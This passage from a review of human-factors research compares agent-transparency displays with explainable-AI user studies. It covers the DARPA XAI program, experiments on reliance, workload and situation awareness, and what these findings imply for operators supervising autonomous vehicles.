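where k is the number of studies, s is the typical standard error of a single study, and τ is the spread of the true effects. Suppose ten studies have an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations and s is 0.3. If the studies resemble one another and τ is 0.1, the 95% interval for the average runs from 0.10 to 0.50, and the analyst reports a benefit. If τ is 0.5, the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.66, and the analyst cannot rule out an average of zero. The average is the same in both cases.

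The literature on transparency looks much more like the second case. Studies have used "high transparency" to mean bar charts of a calculation, coloured zones on a map, the age of a fog report and a panel of workload thresholds. Their tasks range from half-minute choices to running a nuclear plant. Tatasciore and colleagues could estimate an average fairly precisely because their six experiments shared one task and nearly the same displays. Rajabiyazdi's result shows that the average over such varied displays across the literature is too uncertain for a designer to rely on, not that transparency fails. A designer in any case needs to know whether a particular display works for a particular job.

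This reading makes it easier to reconcile the favourable reviews with the sceptical one. Some displays have helped people in particular tasks, more often by encouraging them to accept good advice than by helping them reject bad advice. No reviewer has shown that adding a level of the SAT model reliably improves performance, and Wright's experiments are evidence against it.

### Agents that follow a script

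Few of these experiments needed a working agent. Boyce and colleagues' robot was an icon that followed a fixed path. In the Australian task, the experimenters decided in advance which recommendations would be wrong and why. The software in the pilots' experiment could "predict" workload five seconds ahead because it had access to the file that listed the coming events. The experimenters also set its skill at the tasks to about 80%, and the simulator played static when the software was supposed to have tuned the radio wrongly.

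Experimenters script the agent because they need to know which advice is bad to calculate how often participants correctly reject it. Scripting also keeps the agent's mistakes the same across displays, so that the comparison is fair. But the person who writes a scripted recommendation also writes the reasoning for it, so the displayed explanation is accurate by construction.

In the Australian task, the display also shows the adviser's errors. If the adviser overlooks rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol is missing from its bar chart. If it miscalculates the effect of the rain, the chart contains the wrong number. A participant can therefore find every mistake that leads to bad advice by comparing the chart with the map. The confidence labels are also dependable, because the experimenters made "highly confident" advice right nine times out of ten.

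A trained model's heat maps and written reasons may not accurately reflect how it reached its advice. Operators would then have to judge both the advice and the accuracy of the explanation, but the scripted experiments tested only whether they could judge the advice. The experiments' findings should carry over best to route planners that store their goals and constraints explicitly.

Participants in the Australian experiments saw an accurate account of the adviser's calculation that showed every consequential error, yet on average they rejected no more bad advice than people without it. This is more worrying when the account may itself be wrong, because there is little reason to expect operators to do better with such an account.

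## User studies of explanations and the DARPA program

DARPA's Explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021 and paid research teams to build learned systems and test their explanations on people. These systems had to generate their own explanations, unlike the scripted agents in the simulator experiments.

### The 2016 call for proposals

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call that opened the program, defines the intended user as someone who depends on an AI system's decisions, recommendations or actions and so needs to understand the reasons for them. One example is an intelligence analyst who has to decide which recommendations to investigate from an algorithm that searches large collections of data. Another is a test operator who tries out a new autonomous system and has to decide how to use it in future missions. According to Gunning and Aha, DARPA chose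 "explainable" over "transparent" or "interpretable" partly because the program drew on the psychology of how people explain things to one another.

The call proposed three technical strategies. Under "deep explanation", researchers would change a neural network or its training so that it learned features people could name, or they would train a second network to write explanations, as captioning programs describe pictures. "Interpretable models" would be readable from the start, like those Rudin recommends. "Model induction" meant fitting a simpler model to a trained one, as LIME does.

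The call also suggested that model induction might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. A plausible story can have low fidelity, and none of DARPA's proposed measures of effectiveness tested fidelity directly. A team could therefore get good user ratings for an explanation that misdescribed its model.

Teams could work on data analytics, autonomy or both. In data analytics, a system classified events in mixed collections of video, images and text, and the analyst weeded out its false alarms. In autonomy, a simulated vehicle or other agent learned a policy through reinforcement learning. DARPA wanted explanations of the higher-level decisions that matter to the person managing the mission, and had little interest in the agent's motor control.

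### Explanations for the after-action review

For autonomous systems, DARPA planned to deliver the explanations after the mission. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders on the day after the call appeared, described the two problem areas. In data analytics, the system explains why it recommended an item, and the analyst decides whether to report or pursue it. In autonomy, the system "explains behavior in an after-action review", and the "operator decides which future tasks to delegate". The same wording appears in Gunning's 2017 progress update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and in the 2019 article by Gunning and Aha.

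Under this plan, the operator of the reconnaissance vehicles would study the riverbed detour back at base. The explanation might show that the route planner had chosen a route with a high risk of losing radio contact to keep the vehicle from getting stuck. The operator could then decide whether to let the vehicle choose its own detours next time. That decision depends on the operator's mental model of the planner and is not urgent. The plan did not propose using the explanation to monitor the vehicle while it moved.

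The call's evaluation sequence seems to conflict with this, because the system explains its decisions "while the user is performing related domain tasks", which sounds like live use. Gunning's speaker notes remove most of the conflict, because they describe the user's task in the autonomy area as deciding how and when to use the system on future missions. But DARPA did not rule out live explanations, and some of the abilities it wanted to measure, such as predicting what the system will do, would also help an operator in the middle of a mission.

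The detail about timing was easy to leave out. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016), a news report from the same month, described an investment in AI that can "explain itself as it works". A reader would expect something like a transparency display.

### The teams and the measures

DARPA selected eleven development teams. Three, led by the University of California, Berkeley, Charles River Analytics and UCLA, worked on both autonomy and data analytics. Another three, led by Oregon State University, PARC and Carnegie Mellon University, worked only on autonomy, and the other five worked only on data analytics. A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), reviewed the psychology of explanation. DARPA also wanted this team to build a computational model to predict how well a given explanation would work. The Naval Research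 Laboratory was the evaluator.

Gunning's 2016 briefing listed five kinds of measure. The examples in the last column come from the reconnaissance mission.

| Measure | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Ratings of how clear and useful the explanation is | The operator rates the account of the detour 4 out of 5 |
| Mental model | Understanding single decisions and the whole system, predicting what it will do and how to intervene | The operator predicts which route the planner would take at a flooded ford |
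| Task performance | Whether the explanation improves the user's decisions | The operator delegates detours only on terrain the planner handles well |
| Trust | Whether future use and trust are appropriate | The operator stops relying on "truck" labels in shade |
| Correctability | Identifying and correcting the system's errors | The operator finds and removes an obsolete map |

DARPA treated the last measure as extra credit, because it expected correction to be beyond most machine learning of the time.

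The IHMC team arranged most of these measures in a causal chain in which an explanation improves the user's mental model, a better mental model improves performance, and the user comes to trust and use the system appropriately. Any step can fail. An operator may like an explanation but learn nothing from it, or learn how the planner works but still make the same decisions. High satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of better performance.

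For the first evaluations, the Naval Research Laboratory specified four conditions: the new system with explanations, the same system without them, the system with partial explanations, and a conventional system that could not explain its output. The conventional system matters because making a model explainable might reduce its accuracy, and an experiment that only switched the explanations on and off would not detect that loss.

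### What the program found

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Turek, who succeeded Gunning as program manager. About 10,800 of them worked unsupervised, for example through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 or so through the experiment in person or by video call.

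Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave only the decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough that people needed help, and the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could hinder performance. This is a problem for console designers, because operators can benefit from an explanation when a task is hard, but they also have less attention to spare for reading it.

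Turek also reports that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, particularly in unusual cases. This would be the program's most valuable result for safety if it held generally, but Turek gives no effect sizes, and some of the experiments described below suggest the opposite.

In one of the program's medical projects, a team at Rutgers University explained a classifier's diagnosis of a collapsed lung to radiologists by showing them training images chosen to teach them how the classifier decided. The radiologists became better at predicting the classifier's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. They had a good mental model of the classifier, but that alone isn't enough to diagnose a patient correctly.

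Some of the benefits went to developers. The Berkeley team used explanation methods to check whether a classifier's evidence for a label resembled the evidence it had relied on in training, and to correct the classifier's first guess when the two differed. This raised accuracy on bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0% without any user reading an explanation. Berkeley researchers also found that people trusted a self-driving system more when they could give it advice as well as receive explanations. Accepting advice gives the system some of the directability that human factors researchers ask for.

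The planned computational model of explanation did not work out. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by the program's managers and evaluator, calls it "a bridge too far" and reports that the psychology team produced descriptive models instead. The program also gave up its plan to test every team on common problems, because the managers came to think a wider range of tasks would teach them more. Instead, the evaluator scored the design of each team's study. The 12,700 participants were therefore not part of one large experiment, and their results cannot show which of the three technical strategies worked best.

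### Agents that could not be explained

The Charles River team found that some agents lack coherent reasons for what they do. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that played the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies by turning into side streets at the last moment. The team wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy", which imply that the agent would have carried on if the enemy had not been there. But when they removed enemies or moved the player, the agent's responses followed no consistent pattern and its score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met, so an explanation that it was avoiding enemies would have been plausible but false.

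In their main study, Druce and colleagues paired people with an AI helper in a small StarCraft II game. The player defended a base with two groups of five marines and could command both groups or hand one to the AI, which did well in some situations and badly in others. The team judged the agent too complex to explain in real time, so they put the explanations in an after-action review. Players could replay a game, select any of the AI's actions and see which factors had led to it, such as the number of enemies in one half of the map.

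Players first performed the whole task themselves, then played with the AI, and then did so again after studying the explanations. Their mental models and joint performance with the AI improved after the explanations. Practice could have produced some of that gain, but Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. This supports the 2016 plan well, since players used what they had learned to decide when to delegate. They first had to overcome some badly mistaken beliefs, as all of them had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours and expected this AI to behave like the AI in commercial games.

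### The Oregon State studies

The Oregon State team tested the review procedure itself. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues summarise a series of studies that began with a simple strategy game, in which an agent controlled a tank and chose which of four quadrants to attack. The 124 participants watched 14 of its decisions, tried to predict each one, and wrote down at the end how they thought the agent worked. One group received no explanations. The others received heat maps of the agent's attention, bars showing the rewards it expected from each action, or both.

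Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group that saw none. The reward bars helped people predict the agent's next move more than the heat maps did, but in every group success varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group clearly improved over the session. This is discouraging because a supervisor needs to predict what the machine will do, and these participants had a two-hour lesson on a simple agent.

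Dodge and colleagues suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent picture of the game. They built a second agent that predicted future states of a StarCraft II battle and searched through them before acting. Participants could inspect this search as a tree of possible actions and outcomes. In a comparison of 22 people, those who saw the full tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, while those who saw only the tree's first step made 20. The count shows that people used the tree, but it does not measure whether their conclusions were correct.

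The researchers then noticed that participants spent much of their effort working out how to do the assessment, so they adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the mid-1970s for human units. In their version for AI, a facilitator first explains the domain and the agent's objective. For each decision under review, the participant considers what should happen, watches what happens, explains why, and writes down a lesson. At the end, the participant draws general conclusions about the agent. In an early study, participants answered these questions at every third decision of a 22-decision game.

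A later experiment tested whether this procedure helped people find ten flaws in the agent's reasoning. All participants had the same explanations, but only some had the review questions. Those with the questions filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the ten flaws, and a larger share of their reports described real flaws.

Both groups could read the same explanations, so the gain came from the procedure. The experiment does not show how much the explanations contributed, since nobody followed the procedure without them. Dodge and colleagues think that predicting the agent's move before seeing it made people engage with its reasoning instead of passively agreeing with it, although they didn't test this step separately. They conclude that learning from explanations is a form of education, which needs exercises as well as material.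 Such exercises suit debriefings much better than live operation.

### Tests that measure the wrong task

In many experiments on explanations, participants predict what an AI will answer. This is a proxy task, a convenient substitute for the decision the AI is supposed to help with. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from a proxy task carry over to the real decision.

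Their participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. In the proxy task, they predicted whether a simulated AI would judge that fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. In the real task, they made that judgement themselves with the AI's advice. Half of the explanations showed four similar meals, and the other half listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was right 75% of the time.

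| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: which AI people trusted more | 58% | 42% |
| Real task: which AI people trusted more | 35% | 65% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the similar meals in the proxy task but the list of ingredients in the real task, so a designer's choice would have depended on which task they relied on. Choosing the list because people said they trusted it more after the real task would have left them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

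Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but they can skip it when judging a meal. When the researchers asked eleven other people to think aloud during the real task, most preferred the examples of similar meals, as participants in the proxy task had, probably because having to talk about the explanations made them pay more attention. Experimenters who ask operators to comment on a display as they use it may therefore overestimate how closely operators would read it during a mission.

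The explanations helped overall. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations. But anyone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time.

### Explanations that make wrong advice persuasive

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier experiments that reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In each of them, the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In one, people working alone detected fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, people given the AI's advice with explanations about 75%, and the AI alone 87%. The explanations had brought people's decisions closer to the AI's, which helps only when the AI is right.

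Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the exam questions.

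People shown only the AI's recommendation and confidence did better than either people or the AI working alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews, for instance, accuracy was 89% with confidence alone and 88% with the AI's main reasons added. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

Overall accuracy can hide such a change. If the AI is right with probability p, and explanations add a points to people's accuracy when it is right and remove b points when it is wrong, then

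change in overall accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

The AI was right on 84% of the reviews. Suppose explanations raise people's accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right and lower it by 10 points when the AI is wrong. The net change is 0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10 = 0.08 points, so an experimenter who reported only overall accuracy would conclude that the explanations made no difference. On the reconnaissance mission, however, a false "truck" report might do much more harm than a missed truck, and explanations would make the operator more likely to pass on the false report.

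Bansal and colleagues wrote some explanations by hand, in case the automatic ones were poor, but accuracy did not improve significantly. They also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not rise significantly. On a question with four possible answers, someone who rightly rejects the AI's choice can still pick another wrong one.

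The book reviews were an exception, in that explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those errors without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught them to rely on the AI less.

This may also help reconcile these experiments with Turek's finding that explanations are most useful when the AI is wrong. An explanation can expose an error if it contains something the user can check. In one of the meal photographs, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the similar meals it displayed made the confusion visible. A highlighted phrase in a beer review is less revealing. The phrase is in the review and does sound positive, so it reads as evidence for the wrong answer. A heat map on the tyre tracks beside a shape could expose an error or reinforce it, depending on whether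 the operator takes the tracks as a warning about the classifier or as further proof of a truck.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers many more experiments and supports the general pattern. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the stronger of the two, person or AI, working alone. Explanations made no reliable difference to these results. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Combinations did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI, presumably because those people could tell when to overrule it. The average covers many kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show that every kind is useless.

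### Explaining what an agent did

Experiments with agents that act over time have also had mixed results. *ACTER* (2024) explains a failure by finding an earlier action that the agent could have changed to prevent it. One group of participants saw which action to change and what to do instead, while the other saw only which action to change. Both groups then watched new crashes without explanations and tried to identify the action that would have prevented them. They succeeded about equally often, in 42.59% and 42.22% of cases, but the group with the fuller explanations was significantly more confident. Confidence that rises without accuracy is miscalibrated, and on a reconnaissance mission it would give an operator less reason to check a diagnosis.

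People can learn from agents' explanations in other settings. In *State2Explanation* (2023), participants played Connect 4 or a lunar landing game, then interacted with an expert agent that explained its moves, and played again. The explanations significantly improved their later scores. But the participants were learning to play the game themselves, whereas a supervisor has to learn how the machine plays, including where it plays badly.

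More recent study designs still separate explanation from control of the agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) asked 70 people to identify why an agent had failed, in an online survey with a median length of 21 minutes. One of its hypotheses was that people who received explanations would trust the agent more, but calibrated trust in an agent that has just failed might well be lower. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested whether laypeople could use a query language to investigate a simulated driver's behaviour, in sessions of about half an hour, including a tutorial. Such a tool could help a test operator prepare for a mission, but an operator whose vehicle has just left the road would hardly have time to write a query.

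### What these designs cannot show about a crew

In most of these experiments, participants work at their own pace. They took about 17 seconds on a beer review and a minute on a law school question, and could have taken longer. On the reconnaissance mission, three vehicles keep moving while the operator studies a heat map. An explanation could improve the operator's decision about the truck and still do harm overall if the operator missed a vehicle entering deep water while studying it. Experimenters can detect this harm only if they give participants something else to monitor at the same time.

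The questions were also independent, so a wrong answer about one meal had no effect on the next photograph. Sending a vehicle into the riverbed, by contrast, changes its battery charge, radio contact and remaining routes. The studies of reviews and meals did not need SA probes because participants had no changing situation to follow. These studies also cannot show whether an explanation helps someone notice a problem in time to take over, because the experimenters always told participants when a decision was due.

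In Bansal's experiments, the AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews and 35% of the law school questions, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. A crew might work with a much more reliable system and not learn of a false label until the convoy reached the road, if at all. With so little feedback, over-reliance could be worse than in the experiments. Most participants also worked alone, whereas in a crew one person could read an explanation while another watched the vehicles. That might make reading less disruptive, or it might leave the two with different understandings of the situation.

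The StarCraft II study by Druce and colleagues comes closest to a crew's work because people shared a fast-moving task with the AI, but participants studied the explanations between games. The study supports using explanations to prepare people to supervise a machine, and it leaves open whether anyone could use them during a game.

One simulator that DARPA was considering in the 2016 call, RESCHU, would have suited a test of this because it was a research environment for the supervisory control of several different unmanned vehicles. By November 2017, RESCHU was not on Gunning's list of candidates for the autonomy problem, which consisted of two strategy games, a driving simulator and the drone simulator ArduPilot. PARC's team chose simulated drones, but it designed its explanations for performance review, risk assessment and training.

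## Experiments that test displays and explanations in the same task

A few experimenters have compared a plain status message with the same message plus a reason, both generated by a working program as the situation changes, or have tested one tradition's content with the other's measures. The StarCraft II study and the simulator experiments did not compare messages this way. Players in the StarCraft II study read their explanations between games, and operators in the simulator experiments read reasons that an experimenter had written.

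### Adding reasons to a rescue robot's messages

In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (2022), Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman based an experiment on their distinction between disclosing and clarifying. They paired each of 72 people with a virtual robot in an online search-and-rescue game. Each pair had ten minutes to search nine areas for eight victims and carry them to safety in a fixed order.

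The robot behaved identically for everyone, but its messages came in four versions, with 18 people to each. The silent robot sent a message only when it needed help. The transparent robot announced its actions and findings, and the explainable robot attached a reason to each announcement. The adaptive robot gave most reasons only once, and in the last five minutes it sent only the most important messages. The messages followed templates like these:

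| Announcement | Added reason |
|---|---|
| Moving to area 3 | to pick up the elderly man |
| You should pick up the woman in area 5 | because I am forbidden to carry critically injured adults |
| Waiting at the drop zone | because the previous victim should be collected first |

Each participant played two games. In one, the person and the robot each had four victims and a separate drop zone, so they hardly depended on each other. In the other, they shared all eight victims and one drop zone. The robot also couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell girls from boys, and had to ask the person for help with both.

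Verhagen and colleagues froze each game twice and asked eight questions about the robot. These are the average shares of correct answers:

| Robot | Separate tasks | Shared task |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% |

When the tasks were separate, any regular communication more than doubled awareness, and adding reasons to the announcements helped little. In the shared task, only the explainable robot's score was significantly higher than the silent robot's. The explainable and transparent robots did not differ significantly, so this result does not show that reasons work where announcements fail. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the 12-point gap between these two robots' scores would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison, but not after correcting for pairwise comparisons among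 four groups.

The choice of questions may explain the gap anyway. In the shared task, two of the eight questions were about which victims the robot could not carry and which it could not identify. The explainable robot gave both answers in its reasons, while the transparent robot's partners had to infer them from its requests for help. One extra correct answer out of eight adds 12.5 points to a score. The Army's squad robot experiment had a similar problem, because participants could answer some probes only if they had the richer displays. The question most relevant to a supervisor, about what the robot would do next, appeared only in the game with separate tasks.

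The effect on reliance was clearer. The researchers defined reliance as the share of victims whom the person found first but left for the robot to rescue. People relied more on the explainable and adaptive robots than on the silent one, and more on the adaptive robot than on the transparent one. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that one message may be the cause. Someone who reads that the robot is going to area 3 to pick up the elderly man can leave that job to the robot and do something else.

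But "to pick up the elderly man" states a goal, and Chen's SAT model puts goals at Level 1, the most basic form of transparency, together with current actions. The same phrase therefore counts as an explanation in this experiment and as basic transparency in the SAT model. A designer might get the same benefit by displaying the robot's current goal without explaining its reasoning.

Neither workload nor team performance differed reliably between the four robots. The lack of a performance effect is less surprising because awareness and performance were only weakly linked. In the shared task, each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.27 more points of team performance. A 12-point gain in awareness would therefore correspond to about 3 points of team performance, probably too small a difference to detect with groups of 18. Trust did not predict performance.

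The robot followed hand-written rules, so the reasons it gave were accurate. It also worked as the participant's equal, not under the participant's supervision. The results therefore apply best to a teammate whose program can look up its own goals and limitations.

### Status on the screen and answers on request

Researchers at Arizona State University distinguished transparency from explanation by how people received the information, treating transparency as a continuous display of a robot's status and explanation as an answer to a question. Their 61 participants watched video from a robot searching a collapsed building. The video looked live but had been recorded in the video game Minecraft. Participants reported victims and hazards by text message, and whenever the robot stopped, they had a minute to work out why.

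The experiment combined two kinds of map with two kinds of conversation:

| | Robot answers only questions about its location | Robot answers any question about the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed map of the planned route | Baseline | Explanation only |
| Live map and status icons | Transparency only | Both |

The icons represented conditions such as battery charge, internal temperature and gas leaks. An experimenter typed the robot's answers from a script. Each participant completed a 14-minute mission with two stoppages, then a harder 21-minute mission with six.

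The live display, the robot's answers to questions, and the two combined all produced higher situation awareness scores than the baseline, and the three conditions did not differ reliably from one another. Trust in the team followed the same pattern, while trust in the robot did not depend on the condition. Participants with the live display reported a lower workload than those in the baseline, whether or not the robot also answered questions. Answers without the live display did not reliably reduce workload.

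Transparency alone and explanation alone had statistically indistinguishable effects on awareness, and workload was significantly lower with both together than with neither. These results do not support the researchers' conclusion that explanations may be essential to awareness in uncertain settings, or their statement that workload was higher when the robot gave full explanations.

The display and the explanations were probably interchangeable because they often conveyed the same fact. The researchers defined explanations as contrastive, meaning that they account for why the robot did one thing rather than another. But the sample questions that participants saw included "Are you stuck?" and "Is that a fire?", which an icon can answer equally well. The experiment therefore mostly compared two ways of delivering status information.

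Its measure of awareness also differs from Verhagen's. Participants earned points for reporting victims, hazards and the causes of stoppages, and lost points for mistakes. Someone who understood the situation but typed slowly would have scored badly. The score measures performance as much as awareness, so the experiment could not have shown whether a display improved one without the other.

When answers are given only on request, the person must also find time to ask. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts who shared ethically difficult decisions with an agent asked for explanations only occasionally, mainly because of time pressure. In interviews, they said the explanations were useful, but mostly in retrospect. When the agent made decisions very quickly, they felt they learned more by watching it than by reading. This fits the National Academies' view that explanations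 are mainly useful after the action.

The experts most often asked for an explanation when the agent's choice conflicted with their own first decision. That is a sensible use of limited time, but an operator who has also mistaken the generator for a truck would see no conflict with the classifier's label and would have no reason to ask.

### Novices, experts and the cost of reading

Paleja and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested explainable AI with human factors measures. In the first of two experiments, they found that explanations could improve situation awareness. In the second, people built a house in Minecraft with a robot, and some could see the rules behind its decisions. Novices benefited from the added awareness, although the explanations also required mental effort. Experts performed worse with the explanations than without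 them.

Paleja and colleagues infer that experts lost more by attending to the explanations than they gained from the information. An experienced player can probably predict much of a building partner's behaviour by watching it. If so, a diagram of the partner's rules mostly repeats what the expert knows, and reading it takes time away from building. If the researchers had measured only awareness, they would have recommended the explanations to everyone, including experts.

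*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites several in which explanations also reduced situation awareness or task performance, and attributes this to too much information. Verhagen's robot caused no measurable increase in workload, but the reasons it gave were only a few words long. A reason such as "because it is the closest unsearched area" is much quicker to understand than a set of decision rules.

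Experience also affects people's attitudes to AI. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* reports that students expected AI to affect their work more than experienced controllers did, and that less experienced operators were more willing to use it. These are opinions and intentions, so they do not show whether the explanations would have made the controllers better or worse at directing traffic. The experts may have been reluctant because they were biased towards familiar methods, as the study suggests, or because they correctly judged that the explanations would help them little.

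Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) offer a way to calculate how much detail to leave out. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* studies explanations that group related features under one heading. Their method searches for a grouping Z that minimises

I(X; Z) − β · I(Z; Y)

where X is the full set of features and Y is what the person needs to understand. The first term is the complexity of the explanation, measured as the information it retains about the features. The second is its informativeness, and a larger β gives more weight to understanding.

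Suppose the route planner distinguishes four equally common kinds of ground. Tarmac and packed earth carry no penalty, sand carries a penalty of 5, and mud carries a penalty of 20. The explanation is meant to show the operator which penalty applies.

| Grouping | Complexity | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Tarmac / earth / sand / mud | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Firm / sand / mud | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
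| Firm / soft | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Merging tarmac with earth simplifies the explanation without hiding any difference in penalty. Merging sand with mud saves another half a bit but hides a difference that could leave the vehicle stuck. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how busy the operator is and what is at stake.

In experiments with people, Sanneman and colleagues linked complexity to workload and informativeness to understanding. This gives the trade-off a firmer basis than Margondai and Mouloua's simulations of a user's sense of control. Someone still has to specify Y, the thing to be understood, so task analysis has to come before the optimisation. If a designer chooses the planner's penalties as Y, the best grouping will explain the penalties efficiently but may omit the arrival time.

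Spaceflight is a harder setting for comparing explanations because a crew member may have to read them while controlling a craft. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) vary the type of explanation, as explainable AI researchers do, but they use a dynamic simulator and assess performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference together. Including preference is useful because the explanation people prefer may not be the one that helps them most, as the experiment with photographs of meals showed.

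### Transparency without a moving agent

*XFlag* (Chien, Yang and Yu, 2022) combines the two traditions in the interface of a fake-news detector. A neural network processes the words of an article in order and classifies the article as real or fake. Relevance propagation then divides the network's score among the words, and the interface organises this information according to the SAT model. In user tests, the interface helped people understand the system's goals, the grounds for its decisions and its uncertainty, with little added workload.

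Applying the SAT levels to a classifier changes what they mean. For an article about a miracle cure, Level 1 might state that the system checks for fake news and has labelled this article "fake", and Level 2 might highlight the words "miracle" and "secret". At Level 3, a robot's display would forecast where the robot is going, but once an article is labelled, there is no later event to forecast. XFlag instead uses Level 3 for the system's uncertainty, which the 2014 SAT model also placed there, so the reader learns how far to trust the label.

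Level 2 also changes, because XFlag's highlighted words are a feature attribution rather than a constraint read from the program's memory. Arranging them under a SAT heading makes them easier to find but not more accurate. Users could also understand all three levels without getting better at recognising fake news, just as the radiologists in DARPA's program learned to predict a classifier better than they could diagnose patients.

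In this setting, "transparency" means little more than a well-organised explanation with a statement of confidence. The word would regain its human factors meaning if the user supervised the classifier over time. A moderator overseeing its decisions on thousands of posts an hour, for example, would have to follow a changing situation, including the number of posts awaiting review, a sudden rise in flags on one subject, and a growing error rate after a new kind of hoax appears. An experimenter could write SA probes about all of these, but highlighted words in a single article would not help the moderator answer any of them.

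Explanations of a fixed problem can still be valuable. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* tested people who diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI agent's help. Their performance fell when the diagnosis was highly uncertain, and the more advanced explanations helped particularly in those cases. The study measured task performance, trust, reliance, satisfaction and confidence, but not situation awareness. Its conclusion nevertheless presents the result as evidence for "transparency". A designer of vehicle displays could easily take that as support for showing more of the agent's plans, which the experiment did not test.

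A classifier can also report on its own competence. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes an experiment in which people classified images under time pressure with two equally accurate systems. One displayed the probability it assigned to its label, and the other a learned estimate of whether it could handle the image. The experimenters predicted that the second would reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also predicted higher overall trust, which is harder to interpret because the systems were equally accurate. Such an estimate would probably be more useful than a heat map to the operator looking at the shape under the trees, because it would help them decide whether to send a vehicle for a closer look.

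Daronnat et al. (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, use the vocabulary in the opposite way. They gave people extra visual information about an agent's decisions in a collaborative task and called these additions "visual explanations", although they based the designs on Chen's SA levels. A search for studies of "transparency" would find the spacecraft experiment but could miss this one, which is closer to the human factors tradition.

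### Where the measures disagree

The two traditions usually differ as follows, although the experiments above cross several of these lines:

| | Agent transparency | Explainable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Let a person follow, predict and correct an agent | Show why a model gave an output or behaves as it does |
| Object described | The agent's state, plan, reasons and likely future in this mission | The computation behind an output, or a policy's general behaviour |
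| Timing | Mostly during the task, supported by training | Mostly after the output, often in a review |
| User | Operators, pilots and control-room crews | Developers, analysts, auditors and people affected by a decision |
| Usual measures | Correct use and rejection, SA probes, workload, trust | Fidelity tests, predicting the model, satisfaction, trust, accuracy with the AI |
| Often left unmeasured | Whether the stated reasons match the computation | Whether the reader misses something else while reading |

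Choosing measures from only one column can change whether an interface is judged a success. The explanations in the house-building task passed a test of awareness but failed a test of expert performance. When the tasks were separate, Verhagen's announcements raised trust and awareness well above the silent robot's level, but the team rescued victims no more effectively. A developer who measured only trust would have kept the announcements even though they had not been shown to improve rescues.

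Users' ratings of explanations can also differ from their results on tests of understanding. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* therefore asked people how usable they found explanations of a simulated car's behaviour and tested whether they could predict the car's decisions. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review covering 20 papers on explainability, found that explanations increased trust and reliance in several studies. In others, they added mental effort or slowed people down, particularly when people received several types of explanation at once. Slower decisions might be acceptable for an analyst in an office, but not for an operator handling three moving vehicles.

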